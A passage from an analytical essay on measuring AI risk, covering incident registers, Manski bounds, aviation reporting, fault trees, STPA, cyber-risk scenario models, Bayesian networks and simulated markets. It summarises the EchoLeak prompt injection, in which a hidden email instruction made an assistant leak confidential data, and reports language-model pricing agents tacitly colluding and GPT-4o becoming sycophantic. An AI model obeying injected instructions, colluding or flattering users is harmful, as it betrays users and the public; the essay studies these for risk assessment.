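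Which incidents a register includes depends on who reviews them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that people review AI incidents by hand and classify them differently depending on their background and understanding. It recommends regularly auditing the databases for misclassified entries.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the filters to favour sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who can attract attention, especially in regulated industries. Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded. Jiao and colleagues found 316 cases of sexualised depictions of children and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, and they warn against treating these counts as a ranking. Dependence on a chatbot develops in private and seldom produces an event that anyone could report. One of their cases is a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI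 chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. His death made the news, but if he had become just as attached and survived, the case would probably not be in any register.

These are also the harms we would expect feedback and gradual adaptation to cause. A software team that slowly stops checking its AI agent's work has no incident to report until something breaks, and no single company causes a decline in the quality of news. Registers are therefore weakest on the harms most central to the dispute over databases and simulation. This makes it hard to argue from the registers that such harms are rare, but it does not show that they are common.

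### Why counts give no rate

Even a complete register would not give the risk of using an AI system. The number of entries is roughly

entries = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

and a rise in any of the three will raise the total. In the 2025 analysis of the AI Incident Database, Tesla had more incidents than any other company that deploys AI, with 39. That might mean that its cars are dangerous, that there are a lot of them on the road, or that journalists like writing about Tesla.

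Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase. The number of entries is a poor measure of cases, because a couple of the twelve describe general patterns, and the researchers estimate that the twelve together represent between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. To estimate exposure, they started with OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all American chatbot users and got about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate how often a chatbot responded badly.

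| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, total harm rose by two-thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. Someone deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire needs the total, but judging whether the models' safeguards are improving requires the rate per conversation.

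OpenAI's tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% and 33% figures may well be too high, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. A Monte Carlo calculation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures gave a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell. There was a 10% chance that both had got worse, and in the remaining runs the trend was too flat to classify. The researchers could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams because nobody knows how many attempts fail.

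Without a denominator, even a striking pattern may come from the way people collected the records. The Agent Incident Registry has 336 cases in which an agent built on generative AI took the action. Among these, fully autonomous agents caused real harm in 54% of their cases, and simple assistants in only 8%. But 76 of the 83 assistant cases are demonstrations or vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed responsibly, and these hardly ever harm anyone. If we exclude such cases from both groups, assistants caused harm in 6 of 7 cases and autonomous agents in 30 of 33, so the comparison does not show that autonomy is dangerous, though it may be.

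### What the missing reports could change

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to show how much a conclusion depends on missing data. If m is the share of cases whose outcome is unknown, then

P(harm) = P(harm | known) × (1 − m) + P(harm | unknown) × m

The data give every term on the right-hand side of the equation except the rate of harm among the unknown cases, which must be between 0 and 1. Setting that rate to 0 gives the lowest possible answer, and setting it to 1 gives the highest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the distance between these Manski bounds is exactly m.

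Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a diagnostic program and a regulator asks each whether it has led to a serious error. Eight hundred reply, and 40 of them (5%) say yes. The true share of hospitals with an error is between 4%, if none of the hospitals that didn't reply had one, and 24%, if all of them did. Suppose also that 80% of the hospitals where a doctor checks every result reply, and only 1% of those report an error. The true share for this group is between 0.8% and 20.8%. The two ranges mostly overlap, so even a fivefold difference among the hospitals that replied does not prove that the checks help.

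The regulator could instead assume that the silent hospitals resemble the others, which gives a single estimate of 5% for the first group. That assumption is hard to believe if hospitals keep quiet because something went wrong. A compromise is to assume that the silent hospitals' error rate is no more than three times that of the others, which narrows the range to between 4% and 7%. This makes the assumption explicit, so other people can argue with it.

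Incident registers contain only harms, so they leave the overall rate of harm very uncertain. If a register lists errors at five of 1,000 hospitals and nobody has asked the other 995, the share of hospitals with errors could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using bounds of this kind, called Manski bounds, to test whether more automation leads to more harm. They estimate that a credible study would need over 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and the number of deployments the incidents came from. They leave that study to future work.

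### Why records work in aviation

Aviation is the best case for relying on records because it avoids most of these problems. An airliner crash is hard to overlook and plainly involves an aircraft, and investigators try to establish the cause, so almost every crash gets through all six filters. Airlines also know how many hours they fly, so anyone with those figures can calculate a crash rate. If crashes rose from 20 to 24 in a year while flying rose from 40 million to 60 million hours, the rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 per million hours.

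Pilots and other staff can also report near misses in confidence through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and cannot take away a pilot's licence. Near misses are valuable because crashes are rare. Suppose a runway mistake causes one crash in ten years and 50 near misses a year, and a new procedure halves both. Two years without a crash would be likely with the procedure (90%) or without it (82%). But near misses would fall to about 25 a year, which the airline could notice within a year.

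This only works if near misses and crashes have the same causes, and if people stay equally willing to report. On the second condition, Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend. Aviation therefore relies on confidential reports to suggest causes, and on crash counts and flight hours to calculate rates.

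Aviation also shows that a record can describe how several failures combine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the industry's standard scheme for classifying human error, which has four levels, from the organisation's habits through supervision and working conditions to the final mistake. An investigator can fill in all four for one accident. In the study of children, researchers chose to code only one failure per incident, and another team could code several from the same reports.

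It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. An airliner stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of later flights. But a company may change its AI model several times a year, so some old incident records may describe a product that no longer exists.

### Mandatory reporting

The most obvious solution is to require companies to report incidents. The EU AI Act does this for serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine or publish them. Laws in California and New York cover only a few leading developers and a narrow set of events, including catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model. They do not require public disclosure either. The New York law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha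 and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

A reporting duty acts mainly on one of the six filters. For harms that pass each filter 45% of the time, a law that made disclosure certain and changed nothing else would raise the number in the register from 83 to 185 of every 10,000. That increase is worth having, but the register would still omit more than 98% of these harms, because a company cannot report harm that nobody has noticed or connected to its product. For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead.

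Some evidence suggests that mandatory disclosure changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after the owners had to publish their safety records in financial filings. But they also cite evidence that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely associated with later breaches after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings regardless of how exposed they were. Unlike a general warning, which takes little effort to write, a mine's injury record is a number that outsiders can check. This suggests that an AI reporting law should require companies to report specific events, along with the amount of use.

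### Near-miss logs

Srivastava and Sah argue for logging failures that somebody catches before they do damage. In one of their invented examples, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month and gets 30 of them wrong. With almost no human review, about 25 of those errors (85%) get through each month. If staff review the decisions, only four or five do. A register of harms would show a large improvement, even though the model is exactly as unreliable as before. The lender would discover that the model was still unreliable only when the reviewers got busy or careless.

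Public records contain very little information about how defences performed. The sources for 390 of the 487 cases in the Agent Incident Registry include none, and Kumar and colleagues remark that people seldom report successful defences.

A near-miss log should also record the number of checks made. A software team that goes from checking every change to checking one in ten will catch about a tenth as many errors, and its log will seem to show that the agent has improved. If the team logged the number of checks, the log would show the kind of slow drift that Leveson describes. Actions are easier to record for AI agents than for pilots, because software can log every action automatically, without relying on anyone's willingness to report mistakes. But the companies own the logs, and there is no widely used body to receive them in confidence, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

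### Fuller records of causes

Ezell and colleagues want records that explain why an agent failed. They sort causes into three groups: how developers built the agent, the situation it was in (including its tools and any malicious text it read), and errors in how it handled the task. To identify these causes, investigators need logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, documents about the system and recent changes to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Basic and non-sensitive facts such as the exact model version would go into every incident report. Developers would keep the sensitive material, including users' messages, and give it to investigators on request.

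The paper illustrates what is missing with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public accounts describe the attack but do not explain why it worked. The assistant may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Those are different faults with different remedies, and investigators would need the logs to tell them apart. (Logs of the model's reasoning would help, though Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.)

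Records like these could capture some interactions that a short entry leaves out. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. With a log of every change, investigators at least have a list of the changes that might have interacted.

Storage time is a weakness of the proposal. Ezell and colleagues suggest initially keeping full logs for a limited period, with longer periods for riskier uses, and cite Anthropic's 30-day default as similar. With a 30-day log, investigators of a case like the Character.AI one would have only the last month of a relationship that developed over several months. The slow harms that the six filters already hide would also have the most incomplete logs. Keeping everything for years would fix this, but it would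 reduce the privacy of people who confide in chatbots.

Each company's logs also record only its own side of an exchange. If one firm's purchasing agent and another's sales agent drive each other into a bad deal, each firm has half of the record, and there may be no error in either half, just as neither bookseller's pricing program was faulty. An investigator would have to obtain both logs and match up the times. Ezell and colleagues expect that investigators will sometimes also have to re-simulate an incident with the same model version, settings and tools. They could then change one thing at a time and see whether the harm still happened, which they cannot do by reading the log.

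## Hazard analysis and probability models

To assess accidents before they happen, engineers in fields such as nuclear power use methods that fall between a list of hazards and a simulation. These methods show how one event can lead to another, but most don't model how the parts of a system respond to each other over time.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to its possible causes, which the analyst joins with AND or OR. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if pumps A and B both fail, and each pump fails 1% of the times the reactor needs it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails 0.1% of the time, the analyst has to add the power failure as another branch under OR, and the chance of losing cooling rises to 0.11%. A fault tree can include a common cause only if the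 analyst knows about it.

An event tree works forwards from a single event and splits wherever a safeguard might work or fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

Timing is difficult to represent in an event tree. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in twenty years on average, its backup generators fail to start in 2% of those cases, and its batteries then last eight hours. If outages last four hours on average and their lengths follow the usual exponential distribution, 13.5% of them outlast the batteries. Multiplying the outage frequency by the two probabilities along the branch gives an average of one complete loss of power in about 7,400 years.

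But operators who see the batteries running down may switch off equipment to save power. If this makes the batteries last twelve hours, only 5% of power cuts outlast them, and the figure becomes one in 20,000 years. An analyst who knows about this can change the number in the tree. The feedback is harder to account for, because the operators' decision depends on their instrument readings, which depend on the state of the plant, and the decision then changes that state. Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear safety, runs a physical model of the plant alongside the tree to calculate when each branch occurs.

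*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in using Markov models, which track how a system moves from one state to another. These models represent timing explicitly, but they have a huge number of states and require figures that analysts can rarely observe. A plant with twenty components, each either working or not, has about a million possible states.

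### STPA, step by step

In Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for unsafe instructions as well as broken parts. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $200. A manager reads a daily report on the refunds and can pause the agent.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. Here the loss is money, and one dangerous condition is that the shop refunds the same order twice. This gives them the constraint that each order gets at most one refund.

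Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The agent instructs the payment system, which reports back three days later, when the bank confirms the refund. The manager controls the agent with the pause button and learns about its behaviour from the daily report, which covers only confirmed refunds.

They then ask when it would be unsafe to give each instruction, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For example, a refund is unsafe if the shop has already sent one for that order, and a pause is unsafe if it comes too late.

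Finally, the analysts ask why a controller might do any of these things. The agent checks the list of confirmed refunds before it sends money, but the bank takes three days to confirm a refund. If a customer gets impatient after a day and writes again, the agent finds no refund on the list and sends another. It can repeat this until the bank confirms the first payment. The manager's report has the same delay, so the manager doesn't notice either. The shop loses money because of the delay, even though the agent, the bank and the payment system all worked as designed. One remedy is for the payment system to record each refund when the agent requests it and refuse a second.

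The analysts found this interaction by working through a diagram, before the shop had lost anything. But they can't use STPA to estimate how large the loss would be. If 1,000 customers a day are due a refund and each has a 10% chance of writing again on each of the three days, the shop sends about 300 extra refunds a day. If customers tell each other about the trick and the chance rises to 60%, it sends about 1,800. Analysts can include customers in the diagram, but they need data, an experiment or a simulation to learn how fast the trick would spread. They can also miss an interaction if they leave someone out of the diagram.

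### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt the nuclear industry's risk assessment methods to general-purpose AI. Wisakanto and colleagues don't think fault trees will work unchanged. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. They can't do this with a neural network, which might also fail in a new way that no one included in the fault tree. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

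The assessor starts with "aspects" of the AI system rather than components. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of fields such as chemistry, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending email) and the areas of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor considers what harm could arise from the system being good at something, what harm could arise from it being bad at it, and how the aspect might combine with others. The assessor then traces pathways forwards from the system to society and backwards from possible harms. Test results, earlier deployments of similar systems and expert opinion count as evidence.

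To estimate how likely a pathway is, the framework suggests this formula, as Murray and colleagues report it:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts these at 50%, 10% and 2%, their product is 0.1%. Wisakanto and colleagues treat such a figure as a rough estimate, since an assessor who underestimates each term by a factor of three will underestimate the result by a factor of 27. The assessor therefore places the result in a broad band, which might span a factor of ten or more, and combines it with a band for severity. The final output is a report card with a risk level for each area, along with the assumptions behind it.

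The framework gives more attention to interactions than a hazard catalogue does. Its pathways can include how harm spreads or grows, such as when attackers notice a weakness and exploit it. But the formula runs once, from left to right, so if one successful misuse inspires copycats, the assessor has to allow for them when choosing the probability of misuse. The formula doesn't help estimate how many there will be. Murray and colleagues raise the more practical objection that the framework can leave an assessor with an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

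### Scenario-based estimation

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, prefer to model a few scenarios in detail. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, the standard lists of these three things yield 560 combinations, which they cut down by asking which are plausible, which have happened before, and where AI would help most. They then calculate

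yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the probability of success at one of the steps the attack needs. If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $30 million a year.

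Analysts first fill in these numbers for a world without AI, using incident reports, case studies and other historical data, so hazard databases are an input to this method. Murray and colleagues consider incident records too scarce to estimate the effect of AI, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They show experts a task and ask how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if this were the hardest task their AI model could do. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and answer again. Monte Carlo propagation then carries their uncertainty through the formula to produce a distribution of yearly damage. A regulator could use this distribution to find the chance that damage will exceed, say, $1 billion.

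In a small check on the process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three, which is some evidence that he was paying attention, but he could still share the other experts' mistakes.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of them. Since a single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were similar to the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems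 of 2025 raised the estimated damage. The reason varied, with AI increasing the number of attacks in some scenarios and the success rate in others. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Another way to cope with scarce data is to borrow figures from a comparable process. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) splits a delivery business into forecasting demand, picking goods in the warehouse and taking them to the customer. Where AI takes over a stage, the analyst uses borrowed figures until there is enough data on the AI system. That seems reasonable for a warehouse robot that drops parcels. It's riskier where people change their behaviour because of the AI, since the figures come from a setting where they had no reason to change it.

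Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although they expect better odds to attract more of them. If AI doubles the chance of success from 3% to 6% and this draws in another 100 groups, experts can enter both changes, and the expected damage in the earlier example rises from $30 million to $120 million. If a new defence then brings the chance of success back to 3%, the model still includes 200 groups and gives an expected damage of $60 million. In reality, the extra groups might give up, which would bring the damage back to $30 million. The model would then understate the benefit of the defence because it ignores feedback.

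They hope to extend the method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They do not claim it works for diffuse harms that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

### When the attacker can try again

The rule for combining the probabilities of an attack's steps can affect the overall estimate as much as the probabilities themselves. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each independently succeeds half the time. If one failure ends the attack, the attacker completes all five steps in 1 of 32 attempts, or about 3%.

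Now suppose the attacker can retry a failed step unless the defender detects the failure, and the defender detects 20% of failures. Each try then succeeds with a probability of 50%, fails and is over with a probability of 10%, and leaves the attacker free to try again with a probability of 40%. If s is the chance of completing the step in the end,

s = 0.5 + 0.4s

so s = 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The chance of completing all five steps is 0.83⁵, or about 40%. Each try is exactly as likely to succeed as before, and only the rule for what follows a failure has changed, but the attack is thirteen times more likely to work.

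The defender can adapt too. Suppose the chance of detection is 20% for the first failure, 40% for the second and so on up to 100% for the fifth, and the defender stays alert for the rest of the attack. The attacker's chance of success falls to 18%. The short equation above no longer works, because the attacker's prospects at each step now depend on how many earlier tries failed. But an analyst can still get the answer from a table with 25 entries, one for each combination of steps remaining and failures so far. If there were hundreds of attackers who moved on to easier targets, and hundreds of defenders who copied each other's precautions, the table would become unmanageable and a simulation would be easier.

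Scenario models can already account for retries, so they are not necessarily wrong by a factor of thirteen. An expert who estimates the chance that a criminal group gets into a network may already be thinking of a group that keeps trying, and would then answer 83% rather than 50%. The model also counts attempts separately, and an attacker who restarts the whole attack sixteen times, with a 3% chance each time, has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The estimates can still go wrong if one expert has a single try in mind and another has a month of trying, or if the analyst counts the retries twice. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine different mechanisms, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen.

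### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

AI companies have published safety frameworks that set capability levels at which they will add safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize these thresholds for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and say that most treat risk as yes-or-no. American aviation rules are much more precise. According to Murray and colleagues, they require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours.

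Jackson and colleagues propose calculating the probability of crossing a threshold with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each variable has a few possible states and a table with the probability of each state, given the states of the variables that point to it.

Their main example is phishing. One variable might be whether attackers have an AI system that can research a person and write a convincing message, with an arrow to whether an employee clicks on the link. In one experiment that they cite, the click rate was 54% for an automated system of this kind and 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose a company's security team thinks there is an even chance that the attackers it faces have such a system. The probability of a click is then

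0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12% = 33%

If an employee clicks, the team should be 82% confident that the attackers have an AI system, because the cases with one account for 27 of the 33 percentage points in the probability of a click. The probability that the next message from the same attackers will get a click then rises to 46%.

A full network would have many more variables, such as email filters and staff training, and would take its numbers from benchmarks, threat reports and expert opinion. It would output the probability that the risk is, for example, low, medium, high or intolerable. Jackson and colleagues have built only small networks to illustrate the idea, and they don't estimate the risk from any AI model.

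Bayesian networks handle common causes well, because one variable can point to many others. They can also handle some cascades. Jackson and colleagues cite research that used them to model domino effects in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit can lead to a major disaster.

A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. Suppose a better email filter leads attackers to write subtler messages, and subtler messages lead the company to retrain its filter. With arrows in both directions, the computer would need to know the state of each variable before it could work out the other. The usual solution is to copy each variable for each month, so that January's filter affects February's messages, which affect March's filter. Ten variables then become 120 over a year, and somebody has to estimate how strongly each side reacts. The tables can get large even without this. A variable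 that depends on four others with three states each needs probabilities for 81 combinations, and adding a fifth raises this to 243.

After the employee's click, the security team updates its beliefs about the attackers. This updating is easy to mistake for feedback, but nothing in the network changes what the attackers do.

Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to test a network. The most demanding is to give it only the data available before a real attack and see whether it predicts what happened. Their examples come from two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a group backed by the Chinese state. Testing a network this way would be fair, but they leave it to future research.

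### The 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include all three proposals' lead authors. This makes its criticisms more convincing, since they apply to the authors' own work, but it also means the paper is not a neutral judgement on whether the field deserves more effort.

One criticism is that most current models are static. They describe a likely attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other within a single attack and from month to month. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could add these responses to a network, but that this would greatly increase the number of uncertain inputs. As alternatives, they mention keeping the static models but replacing them often, or using other approaches, such as agent-based models. The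 workshop did not compare agent-based models with other models, so it offers no evidence that they would predict better. Participants also worried that the field has too few resources to keep any of its models up to date.

The inputs to a risk model also tend to be correlated. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current risk models assume no correlations. This is hard to defend, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

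In the five-step attack, suppose half of all attackers have an excellent AI model and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate for the first step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks now succeed instead of 3%, even though no attacker retries, learns or reacts to anyone else. An analyst who found that 30% of real attacks succeed could easily attribute this to feedback, when one more variable for the attacker's skill would explain it.

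When data are poor, adding detail to a model may give "a false sense of accuracy", according to the workshop report. If experts could be wrong by ten percentage points about each of the five steps, and all their errors run in the same direction, the overall probability could be anywhere from 1% to 8%. An analyst could split each step into two, with a 71% chance of success for each half, and the overall estimate would stay at 3%. But if the experts could still be wrong by ten points on each half, the range would grow to between 0.7% and 12%, although the model would look more sophisticated. The split is worthwhile only if the experts can judge the smaller steps more accurately. Murray and colleagues think they often can, but that at some point the smaller steps leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the larger one.

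This warning applies at least as much to simulation. An agent-based model of the same attack would need rules for how attackers choose targets and how defenders respond, and there may be less evidence for these rules than for the step probabilities.

Validation is the hardest problem the workshop discussed. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe haven't happened. Incident registers can help with smaller harms, but participants pointed out that registers rarely record how much an AI system contributed to an attack, and that damage figures vary widely between sources. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to say what attacks would have looked like without it.

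Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a probability model instead. For instance, researchers could randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI model, compare their success with the others', and check the difference against the experts' estimate for that step. This would properly test one probability, but not whether defenders adapt or whether success attracts more attackers.

They also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but both rank defence A above defence B, that may be enough to choose A. This is a good way to check assumptions that differ between the models, but if all of them are static, their agreement is no reason to think that feedback is unimportant.

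Participants thought that many current methods give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to act on, but a regulator who wants assurance that an AI system is safe needs an upper bound.

### What the EU Code asks for

According to Jackson and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to carry out both risk modelling, which maps how a harm could come about, and risk estimation, which assigns it a likelihood and a severity. The modelling requirement, Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced models and calls for "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define that term, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on its meaning. Companies might therefore claim to comply whether they multiply five probabilities or simulate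 thousands of attackers and defenders.

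## Simulated markets with AI traders and sellers

Markets suit simulation better than most areas of AI risk because the outcome is a price, which is easy to measure, and a modeller can write down exactly how each sale changes it. AI systems in a market also react to each other through the price, so a simulated market includes the feedback that static risk models leave out.

### Pricing programs that learn

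Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on high prices. It is harder to apply when two pricing programs reach high prices without an agreement and without being told to. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen in a simulated market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) later used that market to test language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

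Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Every period, both firms set a price, and firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × A / (A + B + 1)

units, where A = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25). The 1 stands for people who buy from neither firm. A price cut raises A, which wins customers from the rival and from this third group.

If each firm charges the best price it can given what the other charges, both end up at about $1.47 and earn about $22 a period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 from each. Two separate firms would find that price hard to sustain. If one cut its price to $1.66 while the other stayed at $1.92, the first would earn $41 and the second only $20. But if this started a price war that brought both down to $1.47, the firm that cut first would have gained about $7 once and lose about $11 in every later period. A firm that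 expects retaliation therefore has a good reason to keep its price high.

The firms in Calvano's simulation used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for every price in every situation, where the situation might be the prices that both firms charged last time. After each period, it moves the score of the price it chose towards

profit this period + d × (best score in the new situation)

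where d is the weight it gives to the future. It mostly chooses the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. According to Fish and colleagues, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Nobody had written a rule for punishment.

Some researchers doubted that real firms would use such programs, because the programs need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. The result also depends on how the programs learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models, cites research in which whether prices ended up competitive depended on the algorithm's design. In particular, it mattered whether the algorithm also learned from the profits it would have made at other prices.

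### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any extra training. In the simulation by Fish and colleagues, the model receives the unit cost, a price ceiling, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It is told to maximise long-run profit. It isn't told the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and it cannot send the rival messages.

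The researchers ran this market 42 times with GPT-4, for 300 periods each, and measured the last 50. In half the runs, the prompt warned against actions that undermine profitability. In the other half, it mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits in those runs came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt did not give the agents any new information.

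To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the agents' notes. They found 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then went back to an early period of each run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that concern about price wars raised prices, and nobody could run the same test on a human manager. But the notes contained 88,419 sentences, so this concern is probably only part of the explanation.

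Fish and colleagues report similar results when they added noise, made demand unequal, let different pricing algorithms compete, and replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5.2. Margins at real petrol stations in Germany also rose after both rivals in a local market adopted pricing software, though that software may not have worked like these agents. A hazard catalogue could list collusion between pricing programs without any simulation, but the simulation also showed that an ordinary sentence in the instructions can change how far prices rise. A regulator would be unlikely to guess this effect from reading the instructions.

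### The flash crash of 2010

Traders affect each other much faster than sellers do. On 6 May 2010, American shares fell by about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used transaction records from the main stock-index futures market to follow individual accounts. A large automated program was selling futures rapidly. High-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which counts against explaining the crash by a sudden change in their behavior. In this respect the crash resembles Leveson's interaction accidents, in which no part fails.

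Such records cannot show what would have happened without the selling program, but a modeller can remove the program from an agent-based model and run the day again. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, note that models of this kind support the leading explanation of the crash. They also simulate a crash of similar size, which shows why such support can be weak.

In one simulated market, a share is worth $100, and traders who know this buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. A program then sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The price should fall until these traders buy as fast as the program sells, which happens when it is 733/80 = $9.17 below $100. In the simulation, the price fell by 9.2%.

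Many explanations of the 2010 crash emphasise that liquidity thinned, meaning each sale moved the price further as volatility rose. The model includes this effect, but the simulated price still falls 9.2% when the researchers switch it off. Two models with different causes can therefore produce the same fall, and an analyst would need the account records to choose between them.

### Herding

A common worry is that AI traders will copy each other. Suppose a share is worth either $0 or $100 with equal probability, and each trader has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Two traders buy, so a third infers that both had tips pointing to $100 and puts the chance of $100 at 84%. The third trader's own tip points to $0, which lowers the chance to 70%. If the price is still $50, the trader has reason to ignore the tip and buy. Later traders learn nothing from that purchase and may do the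 same, which economists call an information cascade.

If the first two purchases had already raised the price to $84, the third trader would value the share at only $70 and sell. A price that reacts properly to trades removes most of the reason to follow the crowd. Following can still be profitable if the price reacts too slowly, for example because market participants doubt there is any real news.

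*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a classic experiment of this kind, replacing the original 32 financial professionals with language models. According to the main figures, as quoted by Nagaraj and Lee, the models followed their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

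Instructions made a difference here too. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the agents to maximise profit, some began to follow the crowd when this was profitable, though they still missed most of those opportunities. They also followed it more often when this lost money. Investment firms would presumably give their agents a similar instruction, so the reassuring result for unprompted models may not apply to the agents that firms use.

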